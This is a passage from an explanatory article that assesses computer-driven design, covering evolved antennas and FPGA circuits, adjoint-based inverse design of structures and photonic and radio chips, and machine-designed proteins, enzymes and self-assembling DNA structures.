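Linden and colleagues also compared antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices achieved 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. Each satellite NASA launched on 22 March 2006 carried only one evolved antenna, so the 80% configuration is the closest match. These antennas were the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

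These measurements are good evidence that the evolved antenna was better than that particular helix. They don't show that people could not have matched it, because the contractor was working with a different type of antenna. Lohn and colleagues think expert designers would probably not have produced such a shape, and they may be right. Testing whether experts could do as well would require giving them a single wire to bend, the same simulator and the same three months.

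The group also evolved an antenna element for a planned communications satellite. The specification called for two kinds of element, one only for receiving and one for both receiving and transmitting, but the team evolved a single design that met both specifications. Linden and colleagues found that laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

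Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evaluated circuits on a real chip rather than in simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output, and looked for a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone.

The task would be trivial with a clock to time the incoming waves, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it could not be done that way. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

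Testing a circuit took five seconds, during which the apparatus played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit roughly copied the input to the output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very odd waveforms in between. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

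The chip's makers intended its transistors to be either fully on or fully off, and digital designers follow rules to keep them that way. The evolutionary algorithm had no such rules, so its circuits could use feedback loops and intermediate voltages. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at a constant value one at a time and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. This left only 32 cells unfrozen. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. In one case, freezing a cell whose own output was connected to nothing severely disrupted the circuit. He suggested that such cells influence their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

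The circuit has no modules that an engineer could work out one at a time. Thompson writes that a person designing it on paper would need equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it, all at once. He argues that it probably uses much less silicon than a human design would, though he had no human design to compare it with and concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

This freedom made the circuit dependent on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the chip had been exposed to during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 degrees by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Without a clock, the circuit can only measure time through electrical properties that change with temperature.

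The best circuit also depended on the particular patch of silicon where it evolved. Its score fell by about 7% when Thompson loaded it into another region of the same chip, and its performance also worsened on a different chip of the same model. Some retellings exaggerate this loss by implying that the circuit was useless anywhere else. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

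Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not succeed by exploiting the quirks of one chip. The NASA team's random manufacturing errors served the same purpose. By 1998 Thompson had built a system he called the Evolvatron, which Whitley and colleagues describe as a controlled environment for exposing circuits to varied conditions while they evolve. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued this work.

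Soon afterwards the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued the chip, which had been the field's main tool, and FPGA makers began to encrypt the files that configure their products. Such experiments became possible again only after the format for a cheap modern FPGA had been reverse-engineered. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator, a simpler circuit than the tone detector, and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. By contrast, an oscillator they designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 megahertz.

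### Where evolution is still the better choice

Few engineers now evolve circuits directly on hardware. As Whitley and colleagues explain, simulation dominates because a manufacturer needs a design that works on every copy of a device. In simulation, evolutionary methods are still in use in 2026, mostly for designs that change in discrete steps. Each cell in Chenna's radio chips and in the amplifier's grid is either metal or not, so a gradient method cannot measure the effect of a slight change unless someone first reformulates the problem. The amplifier's surrogate model also removes the main drawback of evolution, the heavy computation needed to score so many candidates.

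Language models are also well suited to proposing changes to program code, because changing a single character at random can stop a program from running. In Agentic Architect, the system for designing parts of processors, a language model proposes changes in place of random mutation.

The hope of finding unexpected ideas is a weaker reason to choose evolutionary search, because most of the surprising solutions Dharna and colleagues collected came from other methods.

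Evolution is a poor choice when a simulator can supply gradients for many variables. Several hundred gradient steps are enough for the cube of a million cells described earlier. By the e·n·ln n estimate, an evolutionary algorithm would need about 38 million trials even if the score only counted correct cells. At one minute per simulation, that would take more than 70 years.

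## How can a computer work backwards from a wanted performance to a shape?

In inverse design, a computer nearly always simulates a shape, changes it to improve its performance, and repeats. Despite the name, it rarely runs the physics in reverse to get a shape directly from a wanted performance. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to the shape, while gradient methods first calculate which way to change every part of it. The adjoint method reduces the computation needed for this calculation enough to make it practical.

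### The adjoint method

Suppose a device is a grid of a million pixels, and $p_i$ is the amount of material in pixel $i$. Many simulations of light, heat or bending metal come down to solving a large set of linear equations:

$$A(p)\,x = b.$$

Here $b$ is whatever acts on the device, such as a beam of light or a hanging weight. The response $x$ lists what happens at every point, such as the strength of the light or how far the metal moves. The matrix $A$ contains the physics, and it depends on $p$ because the material at each point determines how that point affects its neighbours. Solving for $x$ is one simulation. The score $F(x)$ depends on the response and might be the amount of light that reaches the right exit.

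The engineer wants to know how much $F$ would change if each $p_i$ changed slightly. The obvious way is to alter one pixel, simulate again and note the difference, for each pixel in turn. A million pixels need a million extra simulations, which at a minute each would take nearly two years of computing for a single step.

A little algebra avoids this. Changing a pixel doesn't change $b$, so the two effects on the left-hand side of the equation must cancel:

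$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial p_i}x + A\frac{\partial x}{\partial p_i} = 0.$$

Solving this for the change in the response, and multiplying by the effect of the response on the score, gives

$$\frac{dF}{dp_i} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,A^{-1}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial p_i}\,x.$$

The only factor that differs from pixel to pixel is $\partial A/\partial p_i$. Everything to the left of it is the same for all million pixels, so the computer can work it out once. Call that part $-\lambda^T$. Then $\lambda$ is the solution of

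$$A^T\lambda = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^T,$$

which is a set of equations of the same size as the original and costs about as much to solve. Every sensitivity then follows from

$$\frac{dF}{dp_i} = -\lambda^T\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial p_i}\,x.$$

This last step is quick because one pixel affects only a few entries of $A$. The whole job takes two solves instead of a million and one.

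Two springs hanging one below the other from a ceiling show what $\lambda$ means. The upper spring has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the lower one has a stiffness of 2, and a weight of 1 newton hangs from the bottom. The upper spring stretches by 1 millimetre and the lower one by half a millimetre. Suppose the score is how far the joint between the springs moves. The second calculation replaces the weight with a downward pull of 1 newton on that joint. The upper spring again stretches by 1 millimetre, but the lower one doesn't stretch.

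For springs, the formula multiplies each spring's stretch in the first calculation by its stretch in the second and puts a minus sign in front. The result is −1 for the upper spring and 0 for the lower one, so stiffening the upper spring reduces the movement of the joint, while stiffening the lower one does not affect it. This is correct, since the upper spring carries the same weight whatever hangs between it and the load.

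If the score is instead the movement of the bottom end, where the weight already hangs, the two calculations are identical, so one simulation is enough. Structural engineers often score designs this way. In optics, the second simulation typically sends light backwards into the device from the exit where the engineer wants the forward light to arrive. A pixel can have a large effect only where both the forward and the backward light are strong.

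Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the changes when training a neural network, is the same method. It works backwards through the network once to find how every adjustable number affects the error. A neural network trained as a surrogate can therefore also supply gradients for a design. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which researchers trained a network to predict how layered particles scatter light, then ran gradients back through it to find the particle they wanted.

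With 300 steps of two one-minute simulations each, the million-cell cube from the previous section would take ten hours instead of more than 70 years. Real devices usually take longer. A device that must work at ten wavelengths needs about ten pairs of simulations per step. Zhang and colleagues note that broadband or large devices can still take a lot of computation to optimise, even though the number of design variables hardly affects how much is needed.

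### Removing the grey

A gradient describes the effect of a slight change, so each pixel has to be able to change slightly. The computer therefore lets $p_i$ take any value from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). The values in between represent an imaginary grey material that no factory can make. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 at the end may ruin the device, because its performance depended on the grey material.

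When designing structures, engineers discourage grey, partly filled pixels. A common rule makes a pixel's stiffness proportional to $p^3$, where $p$ is the fraction filled. A half-filled pixel then has half the weight of a solid one but only an eighth of the stiffness. Because total weight is limited, the search gets a stiffer structure by gathering the material into solid members.

Optical devices usually have no weight limit, so the computer passes each value through a curve that pushes it towards 0 or 1:

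$$\bar p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tanh\big(\beta(p - \tfrac12)\big)}{2\tanh(\beta/2)}.$$

$\beta$ sets the steepness. When $\beta$ is 1, a pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.61. When $\beta$ is 10 it becomes 0.88, and when $\beta$ is 50 it is practically solid. The program raises $\beta$ in stages while improving the design. If it started with a steep curve, most pixels would sit on the flat parts, where a small change has almost no effect, so the search would have little to guide it.

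Factories also can't make details that are too fine. To remove them, the program blurs the pattern before sharpening it, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and nearby pixels. Blurring gives a single solid pixel in an empty area a low value, which the curve then pushes to 0.

Some thin bridges and narrow gaps survive this. Engineers can deal with them by simulating each design as drawn, with every solid part slightly thinner, and with every solid part slightly thicker. The last two versions have roughly the errors that etching produces. The program then improves whichever version scores worst. If a thin bridge disappears in one version and the device stops working, the search can raise the worst score by thickening the bridge or doing without it. NASA's antenna team did much the same when it kept the worst score from several randomly distorted antennas.

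Optics researchers added such rules after showing that the basic method could produce working devices. The silicon device in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* (2015) is a square 2.8 micrometres on a side that sends light near 1,300 nanometres to one exit and light near 1,550 nanometres to another. *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* (2016) then put manufacturing limits into the algorithm. The four resulting designs had no features too small for photolithography, the process chip factories use to print patterns with light. The researchers built and tested one of them, a three-way splitter.

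These rules shrink the design space, so in simulation the best design that obeys them can't outperform the best design without them. The design that obeys them may still perform better once somebody builds it.

### How much room is left?

A gradient search stops at a local optimum, and devices that work with waves can have many local optima. For example, two beams that meet are brightest when one lags behind the other by a whole number of wavelengths. Suppose a component sets that lag, and a lag of three wavelengths would be best because a shorter component loses less light. A search that starts near seven wavelengths will settle at seven, because it accepts only improvements and the designs between seven and three include some in which the beams cancel out.

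Engineers often run the search from several starting patterns and keep the best result. This helps, but it doesn't show whether a better design exists. A performance bound, which is a score that no design in the design space can beat, can show that.

The usual way to calculate a bound is to drop some of the rules until the computer can find the best solution with certainty. Every real design is still allowed under the looser rules, so none can beat that solution.

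Allowing grey material makes it possible to calculate a limit on how much a solid-or-empty design can still be improved. Suppose the goal is to make a structure as stiff as possible under one load with a fixed weight of material. If pixels can be grey, with stiffness in direct proportion to the material in them, the problem has no false peaks, so the computer can find the best grey structure. No solid-or-empty design can be stiffer than that. If the best grey structure sags by 9 millimetres and the best solid-or-empty design so far sags by 10, at most a tenth of the sag can still be removed.

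Allowing grey isn't enough for light, because the problem still has many local optima. Researchers can instead stop requiring the light to obey the wave equation exactly at every point, while keeping some of the equation's consequences, such as the conservation of energy. In 2019, Guillermo Angeris, Jelena Vučković and Stephen Boyd published an early method for calculating bounds on the performance of optical designs. Ordinary gradient searches often came close to the bound in their examples, which were simple two-dimensional resonators. A local optimum may therefore be nearly as good as the best possible design, though this isn't guaranteed for more complicated devices.

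A bound can also be too generous. If a design falls far short of it, a much better design may exist, or the looser rules may allow something that no real device can do. A small gap is more informative and would settle some arguments about human capacity. If an engineer's design is within 2% of the bound, no algorithm can beat it by more than that. I would want to see this gap before accepting that a class of device is beyond human designers, but comparisons between people and programs rarely include it.

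### An aircraft wing and a bridge

Topology optimisation has produced its most detailed structures on supercomputers. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (Aage and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the inside of a full-size aeroplane wing, divided into about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), more than a hundred times the resolution of earlier work. The computed structure has details ranging from millimetres to tens of metres across, and it closely resembles the bone inside a bird's beak.

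Aage and colleagues estimated that the design would be 2–5% lighter than current wings and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. Both figures come from calculations rather than tests of a built wing. A real wing also has to resist buckling and fatigue and leave room for inspectors, and meeting any of these requirements that the score left out could reduce the saving. Even if the estimate is right, 2–5% is a modest improvement on what engineers had achieved without a billion voxels, though it would still be valuable to airlines.

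The potential saving was much larger for the girder that carries the road on a suspension bridge, a type of structure that had changed little in 60 years. For spans beyond 3 kilometres, the girder's own weight limits the design. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) found that this weight could be cut by more than 28% with a girder that manufacturers could still make.

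They worked the main features of the computed shape into a simpler girder and optimised that, rather than proposing to build the computed shape itself. The computed shape contained an idea that bridge engineers had missed for decades but could use in an ordinary design once they had seen it. This is good evidence that topology optimisation can improve on long-established practice, though the saving is again a calculation.

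### Smaller parts for optical chips

*Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, describes three kinds of optical chip component made from silicon nitride. This material loses very little light but bends it less sharply than silicon does, so conventional components made from it tend to be large. The team used gradient-based optimisation to design wavelength splitters (which separate colours), mode sorters (which separate light by the shape of its beam) and mirrors. They built and tested all three.

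Optics and Photonics News' *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components* gives separate figures for the two kinds of device. The wavelength splitters measure from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 micrometres and take up roughly 50 to 300 times less area than conventional ones. The mode sorters measure from 8 by 8 to 15 by 10 micrometres and are about 500 times smaller than conventional designs. Harvard, where part of the team works, less precisely gave the figure of 500 for both kinds in Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*.

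The components are compared with silicon nitride devices based on two standard parts. In a directional coupler, light leaks between two channels that run side by side. A multimode interference coupler is a wide section in which light spreads out and recombines. "500 times smaller" refers to area, which is about 22 times smaller in each direction. The headline of Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* compares the components with "what engineers could ever imagine", which is harder to measure than an existing device.

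The mirrors are about 11 micrometres long and reflect up to 98.5% of the light, so at best about a fifth of it remains after 100 bounces. The team paired mirrors to form cavities and measured a finesse above 160. Finesse is the spacing between a cavity's resonances divided by their width, and it rises as the mirrors lose less light. If the mirrors were the only source of loss, a finesse of 160 would require each to reflect about 98.1%, which fits well with the 98.5% peak.

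Kiyoul Yang, who co-led the work, told Harvard SEAS that inverse design becomes practical "when fabrication realities are built into the optimization". The algorithm included minimum feature sizes of 80 to 100 nanometres and allowed for manufacturing variation. But Bi and colleagues also removed some small features by hand, so the algorithm's rules were not enough on their own. The team made at least some of the devices in a Harvard laboratory. Compatibility with a commercial factory's process is encouraging, but a better test would be how many copies work when such a factory makes thousands.

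According to Live Science, the team has not yet combined the components into a complete circuit. Light passes through many components in a circuit and loses a little in each, so a designer may prefer a larger splitter if it loses less light. Like the light splitter discussed earlier, these components support the performance claim but not the necessity claim.

### Radio chips with a surrogate in the loop

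The grey-pixel approach suits metal less well than glass or silicon, because a half-metal pixel acts as a resistor and turns the signal into heat, and filling in one last pixel can suddenly connect two wires. A group at Princeton University led by Kaushik Sengupta instead kept every pixel either metal or empty, searched with an evolutionary algorithm and made each evaluation much faster.

*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents designs for antennas, filters, splitters and the structures that connect an amplifier's transistors. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict, from an image of any layout, how that layout would pass, reflect and radiate signals. The training data came from simulations of many layouts, not measurements of chips.

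*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the search. The square layouts ranged from 10 by 10 pixels (200 micrometres wide) to 25 by 25 pixels (500 micrometres wide), and each size had its own network. The program generated 4,000 random layouts and used the network to predict their properties. It then selected the layouts closest to the target through small tournaments, altered them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated the process.

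Designing a layout 300 micrometres wide took about 6 minutes, compared with 21 days by earlier methods, which makes the new method about 5,000 times as fast. MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* makes clear that the slow methods it has in mind are "traditional algorithms", so this isn't a race against an engineer. (MathWorks sells the software that the group used for its simulations and networks.)

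The 6 minutes also don't include the work of preparing the surrogate. The amplifier surrogate described in the first section needed about 75,000 simulated circuits. At one minute per simulation on a single machine, they would take 52 days. That is too long to be worthwhile for one chip, but the surrogate would save time overall by the third. A laboratory with many computers would finish the simulations much sooner.

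The group had some of its designs, including a complete amplifier, made in an industry-standard 90-nanometre process. The chips performed about as well as the network had predicted. This result matters more than the speed because it shows that neither the surrogate nor the simulator behind it was badly wrong for these designs. The group built only a handful, so the result doesn't show how often a generated design works.

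Sengupta told MathWorks that there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct". The software can produce faulty or inefficient arrangements, and some may include elements that don't work. Choosing layouts by their predicted scores makes such errors more likely to reach the final design. Suppose 4,000 layouts are equally good, and the network's predictions for them contain random errors that follow a bell curve. The layout with the best predicted score will then look better than it is by about 3.6 times the typical error. A full simulation of the few finalists takes little computing time and can catch these errors.

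The network predicts how the metal structures behave, and the group's later work also automates the choice of the circuit around them. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the arrangement of transistors and the values of the components, then inverse design to produce the metal structures that connect them. The output is a layout file ready to send to a factory. The group reports making and measuring chips designed this way. *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs with Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a leading chip conference in 2025, covers power amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 gigahertz.

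Sengupta described the work for a wider audience in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. That would be good evidence that the designs perform well, even though Sengupta says that people cannot really understand the layouts. But the judgement comes from Sengupta, who leads the group that designed the chips, and the best published circuits are hard to compare fairly because their designers had different targets and used different factories.

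Chenna's program simulates every candidate in full, so it avoids the errors a surrogate can introduce. Gruet reports that his millimetre-wave power amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency and that a design takes a few days to two weeks, compared with six months to a year for a team of experts. Two weeks is hardly a problem for a company that makes millions of one chip. A surrogate is more useful to a group that needs many different designs from the same simple grid, as long as someone checks the winning designs.

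## What have machines designed at the scale of molecules?

Computers have designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, enzymes that cut other proteins, and DNA building blocks that assemble themselves into crystals. Laboratories have made and measured all of these. Drexler's molecular assembler still doesn't exist. People call all of this nanotechnology, so they can easily mistake progress on one part for progress on another.

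### Three things called nanotechnology

Nanostructured materials get their properties from structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across. Some television screens, for instance, contain quantum dots, crystals a few nanometres wide whose size determines the colour they glow. Factories already make such materials in bulk, controlling the average size of the crystals but not the position of each atom.

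Proteins and DNA are self-assembling molecules. A cell or a chemist joins small units into a chain, and the random motion of molecules in water then brings the chain into its final shape. The designer only has to choose the order of the units, which laboratories do routinely. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, based on a particle that assembles itself from computer-designed proteins.

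Drexler's assemblers would build products atom by atom under the control of a program. The nearest existing tool is the scanning probe microscope, whose tip is sharp enough to move single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a surface to spell the company's initials. Xenon hardly forms bonds, though, so they arranged the atoms without joining them together.

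### How a computer designs a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. The sequence determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein can do. Designers therefore start from a shape that should do the job and look for a sequence that folds into it.

Designers of optical chips can rely on accurate simulators, but simulating a folding protein is slow, and the formulas for its energy are approximate. Protein designers therefore mostly use models trained on proteins whose shapes are already known.

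The first step is to propose a backbone, the path of the chain through space without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) describe a generative model for this in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*. They took structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and added random noise to the position and orientation of each amino acid in up to 200 steps. The model learned to predict the original structure from the noisy one.

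To design a protein, the program runs this process in reverse. It starts with amino acids in random positions, and the model predicts a finished protein. The program moves each amino acid part of the way towards the prediction, adds a little noise and repeats. The early predictions hardly look like proteins, but they gradually improve. To design a binder, a protein that sticks to a particular spot on another protein, the designer also gives the model the target's structure and marks the spot, and the new protein takes shape against the target.

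Next, a second model, ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that should fold into the proposed backbone. It typically suggests eight sequences for each one.

The third step is to filter the sequences with a structure predictor. Watson and colleagues used AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In their computer benchmarks, a design passed only if the prediction was confident, the predicted backbone lay within 2 ångströms of the intended one overall, and any functional site lay within 1 ångström. (An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the radius of an atom.) The check is useful because it starts again from the sequence, but it is not fully independent, since both models were trained on the same archive and may share its gaps.

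Filtering can eliminate nearly all the structures a model generates. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* describes a project on a protein found on cancer cells. RFdiffusion generated 20,000 to 30,000 structures before the researchers selected any.

Finally, researchers make and test the surviving designs. Watson and colleagues took 95 designs for each of five targets, put their genes into bacteria, purified the proteins and measured how well they stuck to their targets. They counted a design as a success if its signal was at least half that of a known binder, and 19% succeeded. An electron microscope image of one design attached to an influenza protein matched the computer's model to within 0.63 ångströms.

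On four of the targets, the success rate was about a hundred times that of the group's earlier method. Watson and colleagues attribute roughly a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and another to filtering with AlphaFold2. Better evaluation therefore helped about as much as better proposals, as participants in the Foresight workshops would have expected.

### How many binders work

Before these models, generally fewer than 1% of designed binders worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01% did, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Laboratories had to screen thousands of designs and then improve the few that bound their targets.

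A newer program, BindCraft, uses gradients much as designers of optical chips do. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains the procedure. BindCraft starts from a random sequence and has AlphaFold2 predict how the protein would sit against its target. It then uses backpropagation to find changes to the sequence that make the prediction more confident and the two proteins touch in more places. After many such changes, a version of ProteinMPNN redesigns the parts that don't touch the target, to make the protein easier to produce. Finally, a version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on pairs of proteins checks the design. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* adds that BindCraft can allow for changes in the target's shape, because it models both proteins together.

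*One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports laboratory success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. In tests on two proteins that restrain the immune system, 13 of 53 designs bound PD-1 and 7 of 9 bound PD-L1. Because only nine designs were tested on PD-L1, the true rate for that target could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The average across targets was 46%, according to the newsletter Plenty of Room.

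Other developers report similar success rates. *Latent-X* (2025), which describes a model of the same name, gives 10–64% for small protein binders and 91–100% for macrocycles (short rings of amino acids). These rates come from the model's developers, and each group chooses its own targets and thresholds for success.

Pooled results are less impressive. The AI company Anthropic used a collection of 3,532 tested designs for 13 targets to measure how well structure predictors could pick out the designs that bound, which numbered 391, or 11%. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the best single predictor scored 0.62 and AlphaFold3, the strongest in an earlier comparison, scored 0.55. Many failed designs still rank above working ones, so researchers still have to test designs in the laboratory.

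A program can also do worse on tasks it wasn't designed for. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, ordinary users applied BindCraft, unchanged, to the design of short peptides. They got good binders for one cancer protein and for one site on another protein, but none that bound the PD-1/PD-L1 pair.

A protein passes these tests if it sticks to its target in a laboratory instrument. It may also stick to other proteins, clump together or provoke the immune system. Still, finding a binder by testing fewer than a hundred designs instead of thousands takes much less laboratory work, so these results strongly support the effort claim. They don't support the necessity claim, because people have obtained binders for decades by injecting animals with a target and collecting the antibodies. People could also use protein-design tools to make harmful proteins, which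 is a reason to control access to some of these tools and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### Enzymes that cut other proteins

A binder only has to hold its target, but an enzyme must also position a few atoms precisely enough to start a reaction and then release the products. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* notes that most design methods need many trials and mostly produce enzymes with low activity. It presents a method for two other reactions, and the resulting enzymes rivalled ones that other researchers had improved by evolution in the laboratory.

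David Baker's protein-design group at the University of Washington built RFdiffusion2 to design enzymes. The Institute for Protein Design's *Introducing RFdiffusion2* (2025) reports that the program solved all 41 problems in a computer benchmark, while the best earlier tool solved 16. In the laboratory, it produced active enzymes for five reactions, with fewer than 100 designs tested for each.

Baker's group then turned to proteases, enzymes that cut proteins. The bonds between amino acids are so stable that about half would survive 600 years in water at room temperature, according to the Hindustan Times column *Scientifically Speaking*'s account of two papers the group published in *Nature* on 14 October 2026. Dividing 600 years by an enzyme's speed-up gives roughly how long the enzyme takes to cut a protein already in place.

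The first results came out as preprints. *Computational design of cysteine proteases* describes enzymes that cut proteins using a reactive amino acid. The best sped up the reaction 30 million times, which reduces 600 years to about ten minutes. The enzymes' folds were very different from those of natural proteases, and X-ray structures matched the designs closely. *Computational design of metalloproteases* (2025) describes enzymes that use a zinc atom. Of 135 designs, 36% cut their target exactly where intended, and the best sped up the reaction more than 100 million times, which reduces 600 years to about three minutes.

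A Russian news article, *ИИ против болезни Альцгеймера* (2026) ("AI against Alzheimer's disease"), gives later counts. Of 69 cysteine designs, 13 worked. Many of the early zinc designs were weak until the researchers also specified the position of a water molecule that takes part in the reaction. After that, 35 of 38 were active. The group then changed amino acids near the site of the reaction and raised the best speed-ups to a billion for the cysteine enzymes and 10 billion for the zinc ones. At 10 billion, the 600 years become about two seconds. (Hindustan Times gives a billion as the highest figure for the work as a whole.)

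The water molecule is an example of what people still contribute. The model could build a protein around almost any arrangement of atoms, but chemists had to work out that the arrangement lacked this molecule. *ИИ против болезни Альцгеймера* also notes that the tools can't yet design directly for a required level of activity, and that one of the fastest zinc enzymes wasn't selective enough in where it cut.

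According to Hindustan Times, some of the enzymes cut specially engineered target proteins among thousands of others inside living human cells. One enzyme made more than 3,500 cuts. Nobody has tried the enzymes in patients, and a treatment would have to reach the right cells without provoking the immune system.

Evolutionary algorithms are still useful here. In *Zero-shot design of a de novo metalloenzyme*, El Nesr, Dürr and colleagues (2026) used one to arrange the surroundings of two zinc atoms. They report that the enzyme speeds up reactions that remove or break phosphate groups by a factor of up to 3 × 10^13, similar to natural enzymes of that type. Their measure also depends on how readily the enzyme binds its target, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10 billion above. The review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* notes that designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient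 than natural ones.

Proteases come closer to supporting the necessity claim than binders do, because researchers had long wanted to design them from scratch but had not managed to. However, researchers can also make a new protease by evolving a natural one in the laboratory until it cuts a different target. A fair test would give both approaches the same target and budget.

### A protein that walks

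In July 2026, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues reported a protein called Tumbleweed that walks along DNA (*Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*). It has three legs, and each foot is a bacterial protein that binds to its own DNA sequence only when a particular small molecule is present. The three sequences repeat in a fixed order along the track.

The researchers wash the track with a solution containing two of the three small molecules, so two feet hold on. They change the solution every seven seconds. The foot that has lost its molecule lets go, and the third foot drifts until it reaches the next site. Reversing the order of the solutions makes the protein walk backwards.

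The team followed hundreds of single molecules using coloured dyes on one foot and at both ends of the track. Each step covers 16 nanometres, and individual walkers took up to 11 steps on a short track before falling off. The labelled foot landed on the intended site 65% of the time and overstepped to a more distant one 35% of the time. The team's model predicts that a walker on a long track would move at about 1.2 nanometres per second and fall off within 100 nanometres.

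People put Tumbleweed together from well-understood parts, as Simon's watchmaker Hora would have done, without using a generative model. A genetic algorithm did choose some of the DNA between the binding sites, so that the feet wouldn't stick there by accident. Nilsson and colleagues say they worked this way because it is still difficult to design proteins with the flexible, coordinated movements that a motor needs. Automated design has supplied possible parts, such as protein hinges, switches and an axle with a rotor. Joining them into a motor that uses a source of energy is still an open problem, and people have so far got further with it through modular design.

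### Particles that assemble themselves

Larger structures can also assemble from many separate pieces. The designer gives the pieces sticky patches and mixes them in water, where they must join in the right arrangement without further help. DNA suits this well because a strand sticks firmly only to one with the matching sequence.

Here inverse design means working out which patches should stick to which. It isn't enough for the target to be stable. It also has to beat the alternatives. If the pieces have time to settle, the fraction that ends up in the target structure is

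$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-(E_i - E_0)/kT}},$$

where $E_0$ is the target's energy, $E_i$ is the energy of each competing structure and $kT$ is the typical energy of random thermal motion. With one competitor whose energy is $5kT$ higher, more than 99% of the pieces form the target. With a thousand such competitors, only 13% do. A good design therefore has to make wrong structures less stable as well as making the right one possible. Even then, the pieces can get stuck in a wrong arrangement on the way, so laboratories usually cool the mixture slowly.

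*Using genetic algorithms to discover new nanostructured materials* (2013) describes an early example from Columbia University, in which a genetic algorithm chose the properties of DNA-coated particles so that they would form a desired crystal. The algorithm reproduced the known crystals and predicted some that nobody had seen. A group at Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out supporting experiments.

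In 2024 Hao Liu, Petr Šulc and colleagues reported a harder case in *Science*. They wanted to build a pyrochlore lattice, an open crystal that should be good at blocking light of a chosen colour. Their software searched for a set of patches that would let the pieces form this lattice but not competing crystals. When they made the pieces from folded DNA, the pieces formed the lattice.

In 2006 Paul Rothemund used what is now the best-known method for folding DNA. He drew shapes about 100 nanometres across, and a program calculated more than 200 short strands that would pin a long viral strand into each shape. The yield, or share of well-formed shapes, was about 70% for his smiling faces when viewed under the microscope.

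A design success rate is the share of designs that work at all, which is different from a yield. Watson and colleagues tested 48 protein designs meant to form 20-sided particles, and only one clearly did. *De novo design of protein nanoparticles with integrated functional motifs* reports a success rate of more than 10% for such particles with a newer method, a large improvement, though most designs still fail.

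### New crystals, or old ones?

The fiercest arguments over automated design have been about solid materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million crystal structures, and it listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. GNoME altered known crystals, used a trained surrogate model to predict the energy of each result, and checked the promising ones with a slower physics calculation. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same atoms had a lower energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

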